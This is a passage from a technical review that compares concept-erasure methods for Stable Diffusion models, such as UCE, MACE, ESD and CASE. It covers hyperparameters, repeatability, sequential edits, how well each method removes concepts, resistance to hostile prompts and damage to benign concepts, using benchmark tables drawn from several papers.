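Closed-form methods have no learning rate or number of training steps to set, but most have weights or thresholds to choose. Sun and colleagues use one weight for erasure, one for general language and one for the named concepts in the preserve set. They set the erasure weight to 1,500 for 10 celebrities, 1,200 for 50 and 900 for 100. They use 1,000 for single objects and 500 for artistic styles. They give no formula for these values, so a developer with a different kind of target would need to search for them.

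The weights don't need to be tuned exactly, because results changed gradually across the range tested. With 100 celebrities, lowering the erasure weight from 900 to 600 raised recognition of the erased people from 3.4% to 7.7%. Raising the preserve weight from 1 to 5 increased recognition of preserved celebrities from 89.6% to 94.5%, but also increased recognition of erased ones from 1.8% to 6.5%. However, Sun and colleagues compared these settings on the same celebrity test that supplies their main result, so performance on a new list of people could be somewhat worse.

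SPEED needs a bigger adjustment, because its threshold for free directions is a thousand times lower for many concepts than for a few. MACE's preserve weight varies with the number of targets. MACE's developers give no value for 50 celebrities, so Li and colleagues had to choose one.

Pruning requires similar choices, since ConceptPrune and *Forget-It-All* both use different cutoffs for different targets. Fine-tuning also has settings to choose, such as ESD's strength and training length. A closed-form edit takes much less compute than fine-tuning to produce a model for each trial, but evaluating that model still requires generating images.

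### The same result every time

UCE's loss has a single minimum, which the formula computes directly, so two runs with the same embeddings and weights give the same matrix, apart from rounding. Fine-tuning draws random noise and time steps throughout training, so two runs end with different weights, and a long run can damage the model. For example, in a test by Li and colleagues, removing 50 celebrities with SPM, a method that trains small adapters, left a model that produced noise for both erased and preserved celebrities.

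Some newer methods are less repeatable. SPEED adds random noise to embeddings when it enlarges the preserve set. CASE and ConceptPrune depend on the starting noise of the images they sample. Fixing the random seed makes a run repeatable, but another seed would give a slightly different edit.

Repeatability also doesn't measure quality. After Li and colleagues removed 50 celebrities with UCE, the CLIP score on COCO captions fell from 26.5 to 13.5, meaning the images largely no longer matched their captions. The formula can minimize its loss and still ruin the model, because the loss covers only the listed concepts and the overall change in the weights.

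Two laboratories can also get different results with an exact formula. When Sun and colleagues removed 50 celebrities with UCE, the CLIP score fell only from 26.6 to 26.2. One possible cause of the disagreement is the anchor, which Li and colleagues list as "person" for their celebrities and Sun and colleagues list as "celebrity". If the UCE runs used these anchors, the two teams solved different equations.

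### Quality as the list of targets grows

In the test on 1,000 artists by Gandikota and colleagues, UCE erased up to 100 with little loss, but quality collapsed at 500.

| Artists erased | Artists preserved | CLIP score on COCO | FID on COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | 31.3 | 14.5 |
| 100 | 900 | 30.1 | 15.1 |
| 500 | 500 | 21.1 | 72.4 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 16.8 | 85.5 |

Gandikota and colleagues suggest that a model needs a critical mass of artists to keep its general abilities. Another explanation follows from the algebra. If the matrix maps 500 names with independent embeddings to the output for "art", it must map the differences between those embeddings to zero. That removes up to 499 of the 768 directions that can distinguish words, compared with 99 for 100 artists. UCE's penalties make the loss only partial, but other words rely on the same directions. The test can't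 separate this effect from that of protecting fewer artists, because each artist added to the erasure list is removed from the preserve set.

Mixing different kinds of edit did less harm. Gandikota and colleagues erased styles, debiased professions and moderated nudity in a single model, and compared it with models edited for only one of these purposes. The average gender imbalance was 0.27 in the combined model and 0.22 in the model edited only for professions. The combined model reduced nudity by 58%, compared with 49% for the model edited only for nudity.

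The celebrity tests allow a comparison with later methods. The table gives CLIP scores on COCO captions. The unedited model scored about 26.5 in both papers.

| Method | 10 removed, Li and colleagues | 100 removed, Li and colleagues | 10 removed, Sun and colleagues | 100 removed, Sun and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 24.1 | 13.5 | 25.8 | 25.2 |
| RECE | 16.8 | 12.1 | 19.7 | 12.9 |
| SPEED | 26.5 | 26.2 | 26.6 | 26.3 |
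| Orthogonal Concept Erasure | – | – | 26.5 | 26.3 |
| MACE | 26.4 | 24.8 | 26.3 | 24.8 |
| Concept Ablation | 25.6 | 14.9 | 26.3 | 25.6 |
| ESD | – | – | 26.0 | 26.0 |

SPEED and Orthogonal Concept Erasure stay within 0.3 points of the unedited model even with 100 people removed. In both papers, MACE loses about 1.7 points and RECE collapses. Their results for UCE and Concept Ablation conflict, so the evidence doesn't favour closed-form methods as a family. UCE may have collapsed in one paper partly because the preserve set was smaller, with 100 people protected in the celebrity tests compared with the 900 artists UCE's developers protected.

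ESD's steady score is misleading because it is measured on everyday captions, which rarely name a celebrity. After ESD removed 100 people, the face recogniser identified the preserved celebrities in only 24% of images, compared with 97.5% for the unedited model.

### One edit after another

A company may receive removal requests over months, and each new edit can disturb the earlier ones. Gandikota and colleagues found this problem in fine-tuning. ESD and SDD damaged the model more when they erased concepts in sequence, with 1,000 training steps for each. With Concept Ablation, the model deteriorated after 1,000 steps in total, enough for ten concepts at the recommended 100 steps each.

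Closed-form edits also interfere with each other, because a later edit shifts the output for an earlier target just as it shifts the output for a benign neighbour. Suppose a developer uses TIME's formula with $\lambda = 1$ to remove the target $(1, 0)$ and its neighbour $(0.6, 0.8)$, with the original anchor output $(0, 1)$ as the goal for both.

| Order of removal | Output for (1, 0) | Output for (0.6, 0.8) |
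|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) first | (0.41, 0.47) | (0.15, 1.05) |
| (0.6, 0.8) first | (0.41, 0.53) | (0.05, 1.18) |
| Both in one edit | (0.45, 0.48) | (0.16, 1.05) |

The three procedures give three different matrices. The differences are small here, but they can add up over many edits.

The choice of anchors can cause a worse failure. In their object tests, Sun and colleagues use "dog" as the anchor for cats and "cat" as the anchor for dogs, which is harmless there because each edited model loses only one class. Problems would arise if the same model received an exact closed-form edit that redirects "cat" to "dog", followed by one that redirects "dog" to "cat". If the second edit takes its desired output from the original weights, the prompt "dog" will produce cats. If it takes that output from the edited weights, "cat" already produces dogs, so the second edit changes almost nothing. A developer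 therefore has to make sure that no anchor is also a target, including targets from earlier edits.

One remedy is to add each finished target to the preserve set with its new output, as UCE's debiasing algorithm does with professions. For null-space methods, each addition uses up free directions, so eventually none remain for new edits. Li and colleagues acknowledge that SPEED may need more mechanisms for continual erasure. Wu, Lu and colleagues devote their 2026 paper to suppressing interference between edits.

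RECE applies UCE's formula more than once, so it gives some indirect evidence on repeated edits. In both papers, its CLIP score after removing ten celebrities was 6 to 7 points below UCE's. However, RECE's later rounds erase artificial embeddings, and erasing these may do more harm than erasing a new name.

Closed-form editing is fast enough to avoid the problem. A developer who keeps the original weights and the list of targets can repeat the whole edit whenever a request arrives, in a few seconds for 100 concepts. The order of the requests then makes no difference, and the remaining limit is the number of targets that one edit can remove without damaging the model. Repeating fine-tuning from the original model would take from several minutes to a few hours each time.

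## Do they remove concepts as well as fine-tuning does?

The most thorough fine-tuning methods usually remove more of a target concept than closed-form edits or pruning do. The gap depends on the kind of concept, and a closed-form edit can match these methods on cartoon characters and celebrities. Fine-tuning also tends to damage more of what the model should keep. Results for the same method vary widely between papers, so the most useful evidence comes from tests in which one team runs many methods on the same prompts.

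### The Holistic Unlearning Benchmark

The *Holistic Unlearning Benchmark* covers 33 targets: ten artistic styles, ten cartoon and video game characters, ten celebrities and three kinds of unsafe content (nudity, violence and disturbing images). It criticizes earlier tests for relying on short templates such as "a photo of Pikachu", when real users write longer and more varied prompts. For each target, a language model listed related attributes and wrote about 10,000 prompts that combine up to three of them. One prompt puts Mickey Mouse in a Hawaiian shirt on a surfboard. Each target also has 5,000 prompts in other European languages and 1,000 hostile prompts meant to bring the erased concept back.

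A face recogniser checks whether celebrities appear in the images. For styles and characters, a vision-language model, which can answer questions about images, compares each image with three that the original model produced from the same prompt. On labelled test images, the vision-language model's accuracy was 83.2% for characters and 82.5% for styles.

In a comparison of seven methods on Stable Diffusion 1.5, none came first on every measure. UCE had the best average rank over nine measures, mainly because it is fast and does little harm to other images, but it ranked sixth on removal. After UCE, the detectors found the target in 0.1% of images for celebrities, 3.4% for characters, 36.3% for styles and 60.3% for unsafe content, only slightly below the unedited model's 64.7% for unsafe content. The researchers suggest that unsafe content is hard to remove because so many words can evoke it.

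The weak result for styles may come more from the anchor than from the formula. Concept Ablation, a fine-tuning method that redirects an artist's name to "painting", left the style in 41.3% of images, slightly more than UCE. ESD and Receler, which instead push the model away from the target, left the style in 9.8% and 3.8%. A prompt redirected to "painting" or "art" still produces a painting, which may resemble the artist's work.

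Translating the prompts did not make UCE less effective. The detectors found 0.1% of celebrities, 1.4% of characters and 20.1% of styles in the images from translated prompts, compared with 43.8% of styles for the unedited model. Most of these names stay the same in other languages, which probably explains why editing the English name also worked for translated prompts.

### Ten concepts under one protocol

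Moon and colleagues, two of whom had helped design the benchmark, used it to compare CASE with other methods on Stable Diffusion 1.5. The concepts to remove were three styles (Van Gogh, Picasso and Frida Kahlo), three characters (Mickey Mouse, Pikachu and Buzz Lightyear), three celebrities (Emma Watson, Elon Musk and Taylor Swift) and nudity. The target rate in the table is the share of images in which a detector found the concept when the model was given the 10,000 ordinary prompts. The hostile rate is the same measure for the 1,000 hostile prompts.

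To measure retention, Moon and colleagues generated 1,000 images of each of the nine other concepts in the removed concept's category and measured how often the detector recognised them. Nudity has no other concepts in its category, so they used 100 words close to it in CLIP's embedding space. Their FID scores compare generated images with real photographs. ESD and Receler use fine-tuning; UCE, CURE and CASE use closed-form edits; and MACE combines the two.

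| | Unedited | ESD | Receler | MACE | UCE | CURE | CASE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Styles:** target | 65.5% | 10.3% | 3.3% | 18.9% | 37.2% | 42.7% | 20.7% |
| Retention | 63.6% | 40.8% | 28.7% | 45.4% | 14.0% | 58.7% | 60.1% |
| Hostile | 55.5% | 6.2% | 2.5% | 13.4% | 32.7% | 38.2% | 17.4% |
| FID | 13.2 | 14.3 | 14.6 | 13.1 | 13.5 | 14.1 | 13.6 |
| **Characters:** target | 85.5% | 1.4% | 0.6% | 2.9% | 1.1% | 46.3% | 7.7% |
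| Retention | 66.3% | 31.0% | 15.2% | 33.7% | 48.2% | 58.3% | 59.8% |
| Hostile | 42.5% | 0.9% | 1.0% | 2.3% | 1.1% | 29.5% | 11.4% |
| FID | 13.2 | 14.0 | 13.9 | 12.9 | 14.1 | 13.9 | 13.6 |
| **Celebrities:** target | 68.5% | 7.8% | 2.0% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 48.2% | 10.2% |
| Retention | 62.1% | 46.7% | 39.9% | 34.1% | 47.4% | 58.9% | 60.7% |
| Hostile | 45.0% | 2.7% | 2.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 27.0% | 4.4% |
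| FID | 13.2 | 13.8 | 13.9 | 13.0 | 13.6 | 13.9 | 13.6 |
| **Nudity:** target | 37.7% | 15.2% | 14.9% | 6.0% | 19.6% | 26.3% | 1.6% |
| Retention | 60.9% | 12.4% | 32.7% | 13.3% | 57.1% | 57.4% | 40.2% |
| Hostile | 73.1% | 24.9% | 20.7% | 9.6% | 42.7% | 59.2% | 2.7% |
| FID | 13.2 | 15.7 | 15.9 | 22.2 | 14.0 | 13.8 | 14.3 |

Fine-tuning has its clearest advantage on styles, where the fine-tuning methods Receler and ESD left far fewer recognisable images than any closed-form method. For characters, UCE removed about as much as Receler and ESD and kept more of the other characters. For celebrities, UCE and MACE removed almost everything. CASE removed less than ESD in all three categories but kept other concepts almost as well as the unedited model. For nudity, however, CASE left the least, and UCE did worse than either fine-tuning method.

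UCE's figures for styles look wrong. After Picasso's style was removed, the detector still found it in 47.6% of images but found the styles of the nine other painters in only 4.9%, so the edit apparently damaged the other styles far more than the target. The rates for the target styles exactly match those in the original benchmark, but the rates for the other styles are new, so the two sets may come from different edited models.

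Moon and colleagues summarise each column with a harmonic mean of the four measures, which falls sharply if any one of them is low. CASE led in every category on this combined score. For celebrities its lead depends on retention, since UCE removed more under both ordinary and hostile prompts. A high score also doesn't always identify a useful method. For nudity, the unedited model, which a developer who has to remove nudity would not choose, scores 0.449, well above ESD's 0.313 and MACE's 0.315, because those two methods reduced retention so much.

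The retention test favours CASE as well. Its retain set was the same nine concepts that Moon and colleagues used to measure retention, while ESD does not accept a list of concepts to keep. For nudity, CASE learned the target from 50 descriptive prompts. The retention and FID figures given for ESD, Receler, MACE and UCE in that category are identical to those in the original benchmark, where one edit had to remove nudity, violence and disturbing images together. CASE had to remove only nudity, so part of the damage attributed to the other methods comes from their larger task.

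### Resistance to hostile prompts

Even in the unedited model, the hostile prompts produced the target styles, characters and celebrities less often than the ordinary prompts, so they are a fairly mild test for these concepts. A method that left little of the target under ordinary prompts usually left little under hostile ones too. AdaVD, which intervenes during generation, was an exception. It left no recognisable celebrities under ordinary prompts but 41.6% under hostile ones.

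The methods differ more clearly on nudity. Hostile prompts roughly doubled the nudity rate for UCE and CURE, but raised it by only about one percentage point for CASE. Moon and colleagues tried four more attacks on the same models, and the success rates varied widely.

| Success against nudity removal | ESD | Receler | MACE | UCE | CURE | CASE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least successful attack | 43.3% | 46.7% | 3.3% | 43.3% | 32.4% | 3.3% |
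| Most successful attack | 95.8% | 93.2% | 83.1% | 99.2% | 98.3% | 34.7% |

Fine-tuning offered little more protection than UCE against the most successful attack. MACE stopped nearly all attempts of one kind but failed against most attempts of another, so testing against one attack is not enough to establish resistance. CASE did best, but attacks still succeeded about one time in three, which is high when a user can keep trying.

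### What training adds in MACE

Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *MACE*, start from the problem that a text encoder spreads a concept over the other words in the prompt. When they replaced the embedding of "puppy" with that of the marker at the end of the prompt, the model still drew a puppy. An edit to the word alone would miss this trace, so MACE works in three steps:

1. A closed-form edit cleans the surrounding words. It uses a loss like UCE's, but applies it to the words that appear with the target. In "an airplane over the sea", for example, "sea" gets the keys and values it would have if "sky" replaced "airplane". The edit does not redirect "airplane" itself.
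2. Gradient training removes what remains in the target's own name. MACE trains a separate low-rank adapter (LoRA) for each target, a small change $\Delta W = BD$ made from two thin matrices.
3. Another formula merges all the adapters into the model's key and value matrices.

To train an adapter, MACE generates eight images of the target and uses a segmentation program to mark where it appears. The loss is

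$$\sum_{i}\sum_{l}\|A_{t,l}^{i}\odot M\|_F^2$$

where $A_{t,l}^{i}$ is the attention map for word $i$ of the target's name in layer $l$ at time step $t$, and $M$ is the marked area. Reducing this loss weakens the name's influence on that part of the picture. Training takes 50 steps per concept, mostly at low noise levels. At high noise levels the model has drawn only a vague face, which could become Bill Clinton or Bill Murray, so changes there could affect everyone called Bill.

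The merging step looks for one matrix $W^*$ that imitates each adapter on its own target:

$$\min_{W^*}\;\sum_{i}\sum_{j}\|W^*e_{ij}-(W'+\Delta W_i)\,e_{ij}\|_2^2\;+\;\lambda\,\|(W^*-W^{\text{old}})P\|_F^2$$

Here $W'$ is the matrix after the first step, $e_{ij}$ are the embeddings for target $i$, and $P$ contains embeddings to preserve. As with UCE, the solution is exact.

Lu and colleagues tested the contribution of each part by removing 100 celebrities from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and preserving 100 others.

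| Version | Recognition of erased celebrities | Recognition of preserved celebrities |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 96.5% | 93.9% |
| First closed-form step only | 67.8% | 85.1% |
| With adapters, merged by a weighted sum | 0.1% | 32.2% |
| With adapters, merged by formula, trained evenly over noise levels | 18.7% | 61.8% |
| Full MACE | 4.3% | 84.6% |

Training MACE's adapters lowered recognition of the erased celebrities from 67.8% to 4.3%, with almost no further loss for the preserved ones. Much of this improvement depended on the merging formula and the choice of noise levels. MACE's first step, a closed-form edit, deliberately leaves the celebrity's name alone, so its weak result doesn't show how much such an edit can remove. In later tests of the same design, SPEED left 5% to 6% of erased celebrities recognisable without any training. A closed-form edit with better constraints can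 apparently match what MACE achieves with its adapters.

Synonyms are a harder test for a closed-form edit that targets a concept's name. Lu and colleagues removed ten everyday classes, one at a time, and also prompted each model with three synonyms of the removed class.

| CLIP still recognised | Unedited | UCE | ESD-u | MACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removed class, by name | 98.6% | 13.5% | 18.3% | 8.5% |
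| Removed class, by synonym | 83.6% | 23.2% | 16.3% | 10.5% |
| Other nine classes | 98.6% | 98.5% | 86.8% | 97.4% |

UCE did better than ESD-u when the prompt used the class name but worse when it used a synonym. Its average also includes one poor result for airplanes, which remained recognisable in 40.3% of images.

### Fifteen methods on six concepts

Moon and colleagues' comparison contains no pruning method. In 2026, Li, Liu and colleagues tested 15 earlier methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4, including the pruning method ConceptPrune. Their targets were nudity, Van Gogh's style, churches, garbage trucks, parachutes and tenches. They wrote prompts with ChatGPT, kept those for which the unedited model showed the target in all five trial images, and then chose 200 for each target.

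Li, Liu and colleagues evaluated the results with a nudity detector, an artist classifier and a standard image classifier. They also measured CLIP scores on 200 COCO captions to check for general damage. The table gives erasure rates, so higher is better. STEREO, like AdvUnlearn, is a fine-tuning method with adversarial training.

| | Nudity | Van Gogh | Church | Garbage truck | Parachute | Tench | Mean | Mean CLIP score |
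|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 25.0% | 0.0% | 1.5% | 3.0% | 23.5% | 32.0% | 14.2% | 25.8 |
| UCE | 79.0% | 43.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 70.5% | 93.5% | 68.7% | 25.7 |
| ESD | 68.5% | 90.0% | 73.0% | 100.0% | 90.0% | 94.5% | 86.0% | 25.0 |
| SalUn | 90.5% | 75.5% | 85.0% | 87.5% | 82.0% | 99.5% | 86.7% | 25.5 |
| ConceptPrune | 85.5% | 74.5% | 76.0% | 99.5% | 93.5% | 100.0% | 88.2% | 25.6 |
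| RECE | 82.0% | 83.0% | 90.0% | 99.5% | 97.5% | 100.0% | 92.0% | 24.3 |
| AdvUnlearn | 83.0% | 92.0% | 92.5% | 96.5% | 98.5% | 98.5% | 93.5% | 25.3 |
| STEREO | 87.5% | 94.5% | 97.5% | 100.0% | 98.5% | 100.0% | 96.3% | 24.7 |

Pruning performed about as well as ordinary fine-tuning here and clearly better than UCE. The two methods with adversarial training removed more than any of these. But some fine-tuning methods did much worse: Forget-Me-Not averaged 44.6% and SPM 60.1%. A method's family is therefore a poor predictor of how much it will remove.

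RECE raised UCE's average erasure rate by 23 points using extra rounds of closed-form editing, without gradient training. The largest gains were for Van Gogh and churches, where UCE had left the target in more than half of the images.

However, RECE's average CLIP score of 24.3 mostly reflects severe damage from removing one concept, rather than small losses across all six. After RECE removed tenches, the model's CLIP score on everyday captions was only 17.6. For the other five concepts it averaged 25.7, almost the same as the unedited model's. The erasure rate for tenches was 100%, but a high rate doesn't show that the model still works, because a model that no longer follows its prompts will rarely draw a fish. Li, Liu and colleagues' own fine-tuning method, CeFlune, also had a high mean erasure rate, 96.8%, but its CLIP score fell to 19.6 after it removed parachutes.

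Averages can also hide weak removal. CPE, which trains small added modules, averaged 82.4%. It reached 99.5% or more for all four objects but only 13.0% for Van Gogh, so it would be a poor choice for removing an artist.

Li, Liu and colleagues also tested whether models could still generate five everyday objects after removing Van Gogh's style. The requested object was missing from 0.7% of images for both the unedited model and ESD, 0.9% for ConceptPrune and 1.1% for UCE. These objects were too unlike Van Gogh's style to reveal much difference between the methods, which differed much more in how they affected other painters' styles. The ranking also changes on Stable Diffusion 3.

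### Why results for the same method disagree

In most comparisons, researchers test their new method against older ones by others. They know how to tune their own method, but may run the others with default settings that weren't chosen for the task. Chavhan and colleagues, for example, tuned ConceptPrune for each concept.

The choice of test can change whether UCE or ESD appears better at erasing churches. UCE's developers reported an erasure rate of 91.6% for UCE and 45.8% for ESD-u, while Li, Liu and colleagues got 43.5% for UCE and 73.0% for ESD. Li, Liu and colleagues used more varied prompts than the developers' single template, which could hurt UCE because the embedding of "church" changes with the words around it. They may also have used a different version of ESD.

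MACE did much better in its developers' tests than in tests by other groups. Lu and colleagues, who developed it, removed 100 artistic styles and subtracted the CLIP score for the erased artists from the score for preserved ones, so a larger difference is better. MACE scored 6.0 and UCE 4.4. When Moon and colleagues followed this protocol, MACE scored 1.5, UCE 1.2 and CASE 3.3. CASE's lead over MACE is smaller than the difference between MACE's two scores. For nudity, Lu and colleagues report an FID of 13.4 for MACE, while the benchmark reports 22.2 (lower is better). The benchmark's designers also used MACE to remove violence and disturbing content, and added a second list of words to its usual one.

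Different preserve sets cause similar problems. Lu and colleagues protected only 100 artists, but in its developers' tests, UCE needed about 500 to spare unlisted artists. With that shorter list, UCE's FID on everyday captions rose to 77.7 after it removed 100 styles. This is a fair result for a user with a short list, but it is weaker evidence of how UCE performs with a long one.

Detectors add their own errors. The benchmark's vision-language model was wrong on one in six labelled images. It reported the removed character in only 0.6% of Receler's images, so it probably rarely detects a character that isn't there, and most of its errors are likely to be misses. That would make removal look somewhat better than it is. Li, Liu and colleagues' nudity detector counts bare feet, bellies and armpits, so its rates don't measure explicit content alone. Their object classifier failed to find a tench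 in 32% of the unedited model's images, even though they had screened the prompts for reliability.

When a face recogniser is used to measure removal, a ruined picture can also count as a success. Lu and colleagues found that after ESD removed celebrities, fewer of the images showed a face. The recogniser can't identify anyone in an image without a face, but a user who asked for a portrait would probably prefer a picture of someone else.

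Some apparent agreement between papers comes from copying. Sun and colleagues' figures for UCE and ESD on ten everyday classes match Lu and colleagues' almost exactly, so they probably don't count as a second measurement. Copying can also introduce mistakes. For Taylor Swift, Moon and colleagues list a hostile-prompt rate of 45.8% for the unedited model and 1.3% for ESD. The original benchmark lists those figures for Tom Cruise, and 6.1% and 0.6% for Swift. One of the two papers evidently has the names wrong.

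A shared testing program would remove some of these differences. Mansi, Raghavan and colleagues (2026) provide one in *eval-unlearn*, which runs twelve methods through the same pipeline with nine measures and records every setting. Nearly all of the methods start from Stable Diffusion 1.4. The public leaderboard compares the methods only on nudity, and none of them removes a concept by pruning the diffusion model.

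## What happens to benign concepts after an edit?

After an edit, a model may stop drawing a benign concept, draw it badly, or draw it in the wrong colour, number or place. Papers that introduce an erasure method mostly check for this damage with everyday captions or with concepts that have little in common with the target. Later studies tested concepts that resemble the target or often appear beside it, and found much more damage.

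### Neighbours of the target

Amara and colleagues built a benchmark called EraseBench for this purpose. They asked a language model for groups of related concepts and dropped the ones that image models already drew poorly, which left more than 100. The groups cover four relations:

- objects that look alike, such as a cat and a lynx
- artists with similar styles, such as Van Gogh and Cézanne
- members of one broader category, such as a goldfish and a guppy
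- things that people mention together, such as a lock and a key

They removed one concept at a time from Stable Diffusion 1.4, using an empty anchor for the methods that need one. They generated ten images for each of more than ten prompts per concept and classified the images with CLIP. The table gives the share of images in which CLIP recognised the requested concept.

| | Objects: target | Objects: neighbours | Artists: target | Artists: neighbours | Pairs: partner |
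|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 86.5% | 85.0% | 72.3% | 69.0% | 88.5% |
| UCE | 41.8% | 82.7% | 21.1% | 61.0% | 86.1% |
| MACE | 15.6% | 66.4% | 20.2% | 49.2% | 70.7% |
| ESD | 24.5% | 65.9% | 15.1% | 40.3% | 70.6% |
| AdvUnlearn | 8.7% | 64.3% | 14.5% | 27.4% | 64.6% |
| Receler | 8.1% | 65.4% | 8.7% | 22.8% | 57.5% |

UCE did the least damage in every column. For objects, this is partly because it left the target recognisable in two out of five images. The comparison is fairer for artists, because UCE and MACE removed their targets about equally well. UCE kept 12 points more of the neighbouring styles than MACE did.

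The averages hide large differences between concepts. After the removal of "cat", CLIP's recognition of the animals and of an unrelated object was:

| | Cat | Lynx | Tiger | Panther | House |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 100% | 94% | 100% | 84% | 100% |
| UCE | 47% | 69% | 90% | 68% | 100% |
| ESD | 14% | 75% | 94% | 42% | 100% |
| MACE | 7% | 69% | 86% | 45% | 100% |
| AdvUnlearn | 19% | 74% | 99% | 77% | 100% |
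| Receler | 5% | 12% | 27% | 15% | 100% |

No method affected houses, so a test on unrelated objects would have found no damage. AdvUnlearn removed more cats than UCE and preserved all three wild cats better, although it still drew recognisable kittens 87% of the time, compared with 73% for UCE.

UCE's best result came from removing "ukulele". Recognition of ukuleles fell from 71% to 13%, about as far as with ESD, but recognition of acoustic guitars fell from 96% to only 78%, compared with 43% for ESD. Its worst result came from removing "goat", which cut recognition of "sheep" from 99% to 37%, while recognition of bighorn sheep stayed at 96%. The difference may come from the text encoder, which gives "sheep" a different embedding when it follows "bighorn".

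The classifier also makes some of these figures unreliable. It recognised only 37% of the unedited model's images of goats, and the share of seals it recognised rose from 53% to 74% after UCE removed "seal". CLIP probably has trouble telling a seal from a harbor seal or a sea lion, so individual results can be misleading even when the averages are sound.

Spillover can also affect concepts that look nothing like the removed one. Removing "lock", for example, lowered recognition of keys from 98% to 83% with UCE, 72% with AdvUnlearn, 59% with ESD, 50% with MACE and 30% with Receler. Captions often mention locks and keys together, which may bring their embeddings closer.

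### Recognisable but worse

An image can show the right animal and still have visual faults. Amara and colleagues describe animals with misplaced limbs, subjects that shrink or run off the edge of the frame, and a general loss of sharpness. They scored these faults with a model trained on human ratings, where a higher score means fewer visible artefacts.

| Removed concept | Unedited | UCE | MACE | AdvUnlearn |
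|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 87.7 | 72.4 | 73.5 | 74.6 |
| Goat | 83.2 | 75.0 | 72.0 | 69.8 |
| Lock | 85.2 | 78.9 | 72.8 | 66.2 |
| Goldfish | 84.2 | 74.6 | 72.6 | 71.9 |

UCE's advantage is much smaller on this measure, and for cats it did slightly worse than the two fine-tuned models. Eleven people at the researchers' institution also compared pairs of images from the original model and from models edited with UCE, generated from prompts that did not mention the target. They preferred the original model's images for overall quality and lack of distortion. Their answers were closer to neutral on how well an image matched its label.

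A test in which a vision-language model answered questions about each image, such as whether a given object was present, gave similar results. For prompts without the target, the share of correct answers fell from 77.6% to 74.3% with UCE, 68.6% with AdvUnlearn and 67.9% with MACE. On questions about whether a visually similar object was present, it fell more with UCE (from 89.0% to 80.3%) than with AdvUnlearn (to 83.1%).

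Adding the neighbours to the preserve set only partly helped. In sample images, tigers and panthers looked better with this change, but some distortion remained, and the erased cat concept gradually returned as the set grew. Preserving unrelated concepts such as a house or a boat did not prevent the artefacts. A more specific anchor, such as "Post-Impressionism" for Van Gogh, did not consistently improve the results either.

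### Red cars, blue chairs and wooden birds

*Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Saha, Saha and colleagues, 2025) arranges concepts in a hierarchy, whereas EraseBench treats each concept as a single name. The top level has 11 broad classes, such as "vehicle". The next level has 79 everyday objects, such as "car", and the lowest has versions of each object that vary in size, colour and material, such as "small red wooden car". Each attribute is either absent or has one of three values, which gives 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 prompts per object and 5,056 in total.

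The hierarchy defines what an edit should change. When the target is "car", the model should also lose "red car" and every other version of a car, which together form the erase set. Everything else, including close neighbours such as "bus", belongs to the preserve set. When the target is "red car", only red cars should disappear.

They removed target concepts from Stable Diffusion 1.4 with six methods, generated four images for every prompt, and checked the images with CLIP and three vision-language models. For most methods, the four sets of results differed by no more than about three points. The table uses CLIP's figures, and its last column covers attributes that move to the wrong object.

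| | Erase set recognised | Preserve set recognised | Attribute on the wrong object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 92.7% | 92.2% | 35.0% |
| UCE | 30.0% | 66.9% | 52.1% |
| RECE | 23.1% | 57.6% | 57.3% |
| MACE | 28.7% | 55.5% | 58.9% |
| AdvUnlearn | 24.7% | 54.9% | 60.0% |
| ESD | 32.8% | 53.9% | 60.9% |
| SPM | 34.4% | 53.3% | 61.1% |

**Damage to nearby concepts.** UCE and RECE, the two methods that use only a formula, preserved the most. In this test, UCE removed about as much as ESD and MACE and kept 11 to 13 points more of the preserve set, so weak removal doesn't explain its lead. But it failed on a third of the concepts it should have kept. Accuracy was lowest for concepts close to the target, whether Saha and colleagues measured closeness by CLIP similarity or by the number of attributes that differed. For example, none of the models edited to remove "blue couch" could draw a blue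 chair.

A loss this large is hard to reconcile with EraseBench, where unrelated objects survived every edit. The prompts may explain part of the discrepancy, since an edited model can get more details wrong when asked for a small red wooden object than when asked for a house.

The same edits often failed to remove more specific versions of the target. Models that no longer drew "a bird" still drew "a red bird". Removing a whole class barely affected its members. After the removal of "vehicle", prompts for cars, bicycles and other vehicles still produced a recognisable vehicle in 94% of images with UCE, 95% with RECE, 92% with MACE and 94% with ESD, compared with 96% before the edit. In seven of the 11 classes, all six methods left the class recognisable in more than 80% of images.

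Whether this counts as a failure depends on what the developer wanted. Someone who removes "vehicle" probably wants cars removed too, but an edit that spread from "vehicle" to "bicycle" through similarity alone would probably also affect benign neighbours such as traffic lights. Naming every member of the class is safer, though it takes more edits. Saha and colleagues found that removing an object's variants one after another suppressed the object better than removing them all at once. They compared only how well the two procedures removed the object, so it remains unclear how much dozens of successive edits would damage benign concepts.

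Removing an object can make the model apply that object's attributes to another object in the prompt. Saha and colleagues tested this with prompts that give the target an attribute and add a second object, such as a wooden bench and a bird. With "bench" removed, the model sometimes drew a wooden bird. The unedited model already put the attribute on the wrong object in 35% of images. The increase after removal ranged from 17 percentage points with UCE to 26 with SPM.

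After an edit removes the bench, attention maps show that the word "wooden" influences the bird instead. The edit doesn't remove "wooden", so the word still affects the picture. The text encoder may add to the problem, because the embedding of "bird" contains information about the words before it.

### Counting, position and colour

Removing nudity from a model can affect prompts that have nothing to do with people. Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues (*Erasure or Erosion?*, 2026) removed nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4 with 17 methods and tested the results on two existing benchmarks, using prompts such as "a green banana and a brown dog". T2I-CompBench++ scores eight skills, including attribute binding, which means giving each object its own colour, shape or texture. GenEval measures how often an image contains the right objects in the right number, colour and position.

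| | Colour binding | Spatial relations | Two objects | Counting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 0.357 | 0.117 | 35.1% | 28.1% |
| SPM | 0.345 | 0.125 | 32.3% | 30.9% |
| UCE | 0.351 | 0.092 | 26.8% | 28.8% |
| RECE | 0.314 | 0.085 | – | – |
| Receler | 0.289 | 0.090 | 25.8% | 26.9% |
| MACE | 0.263 | 0.056 | 24.2% | 23.1% |
| ESD | 0.260 | 0.086 | 24.0% | 20.9% |
| AdvUnlearn | 0.171 | 0.052 | 19.9% | 25.9% |
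| SalUn | 0.121 | 0.028 | 3.5% | 9.7% |

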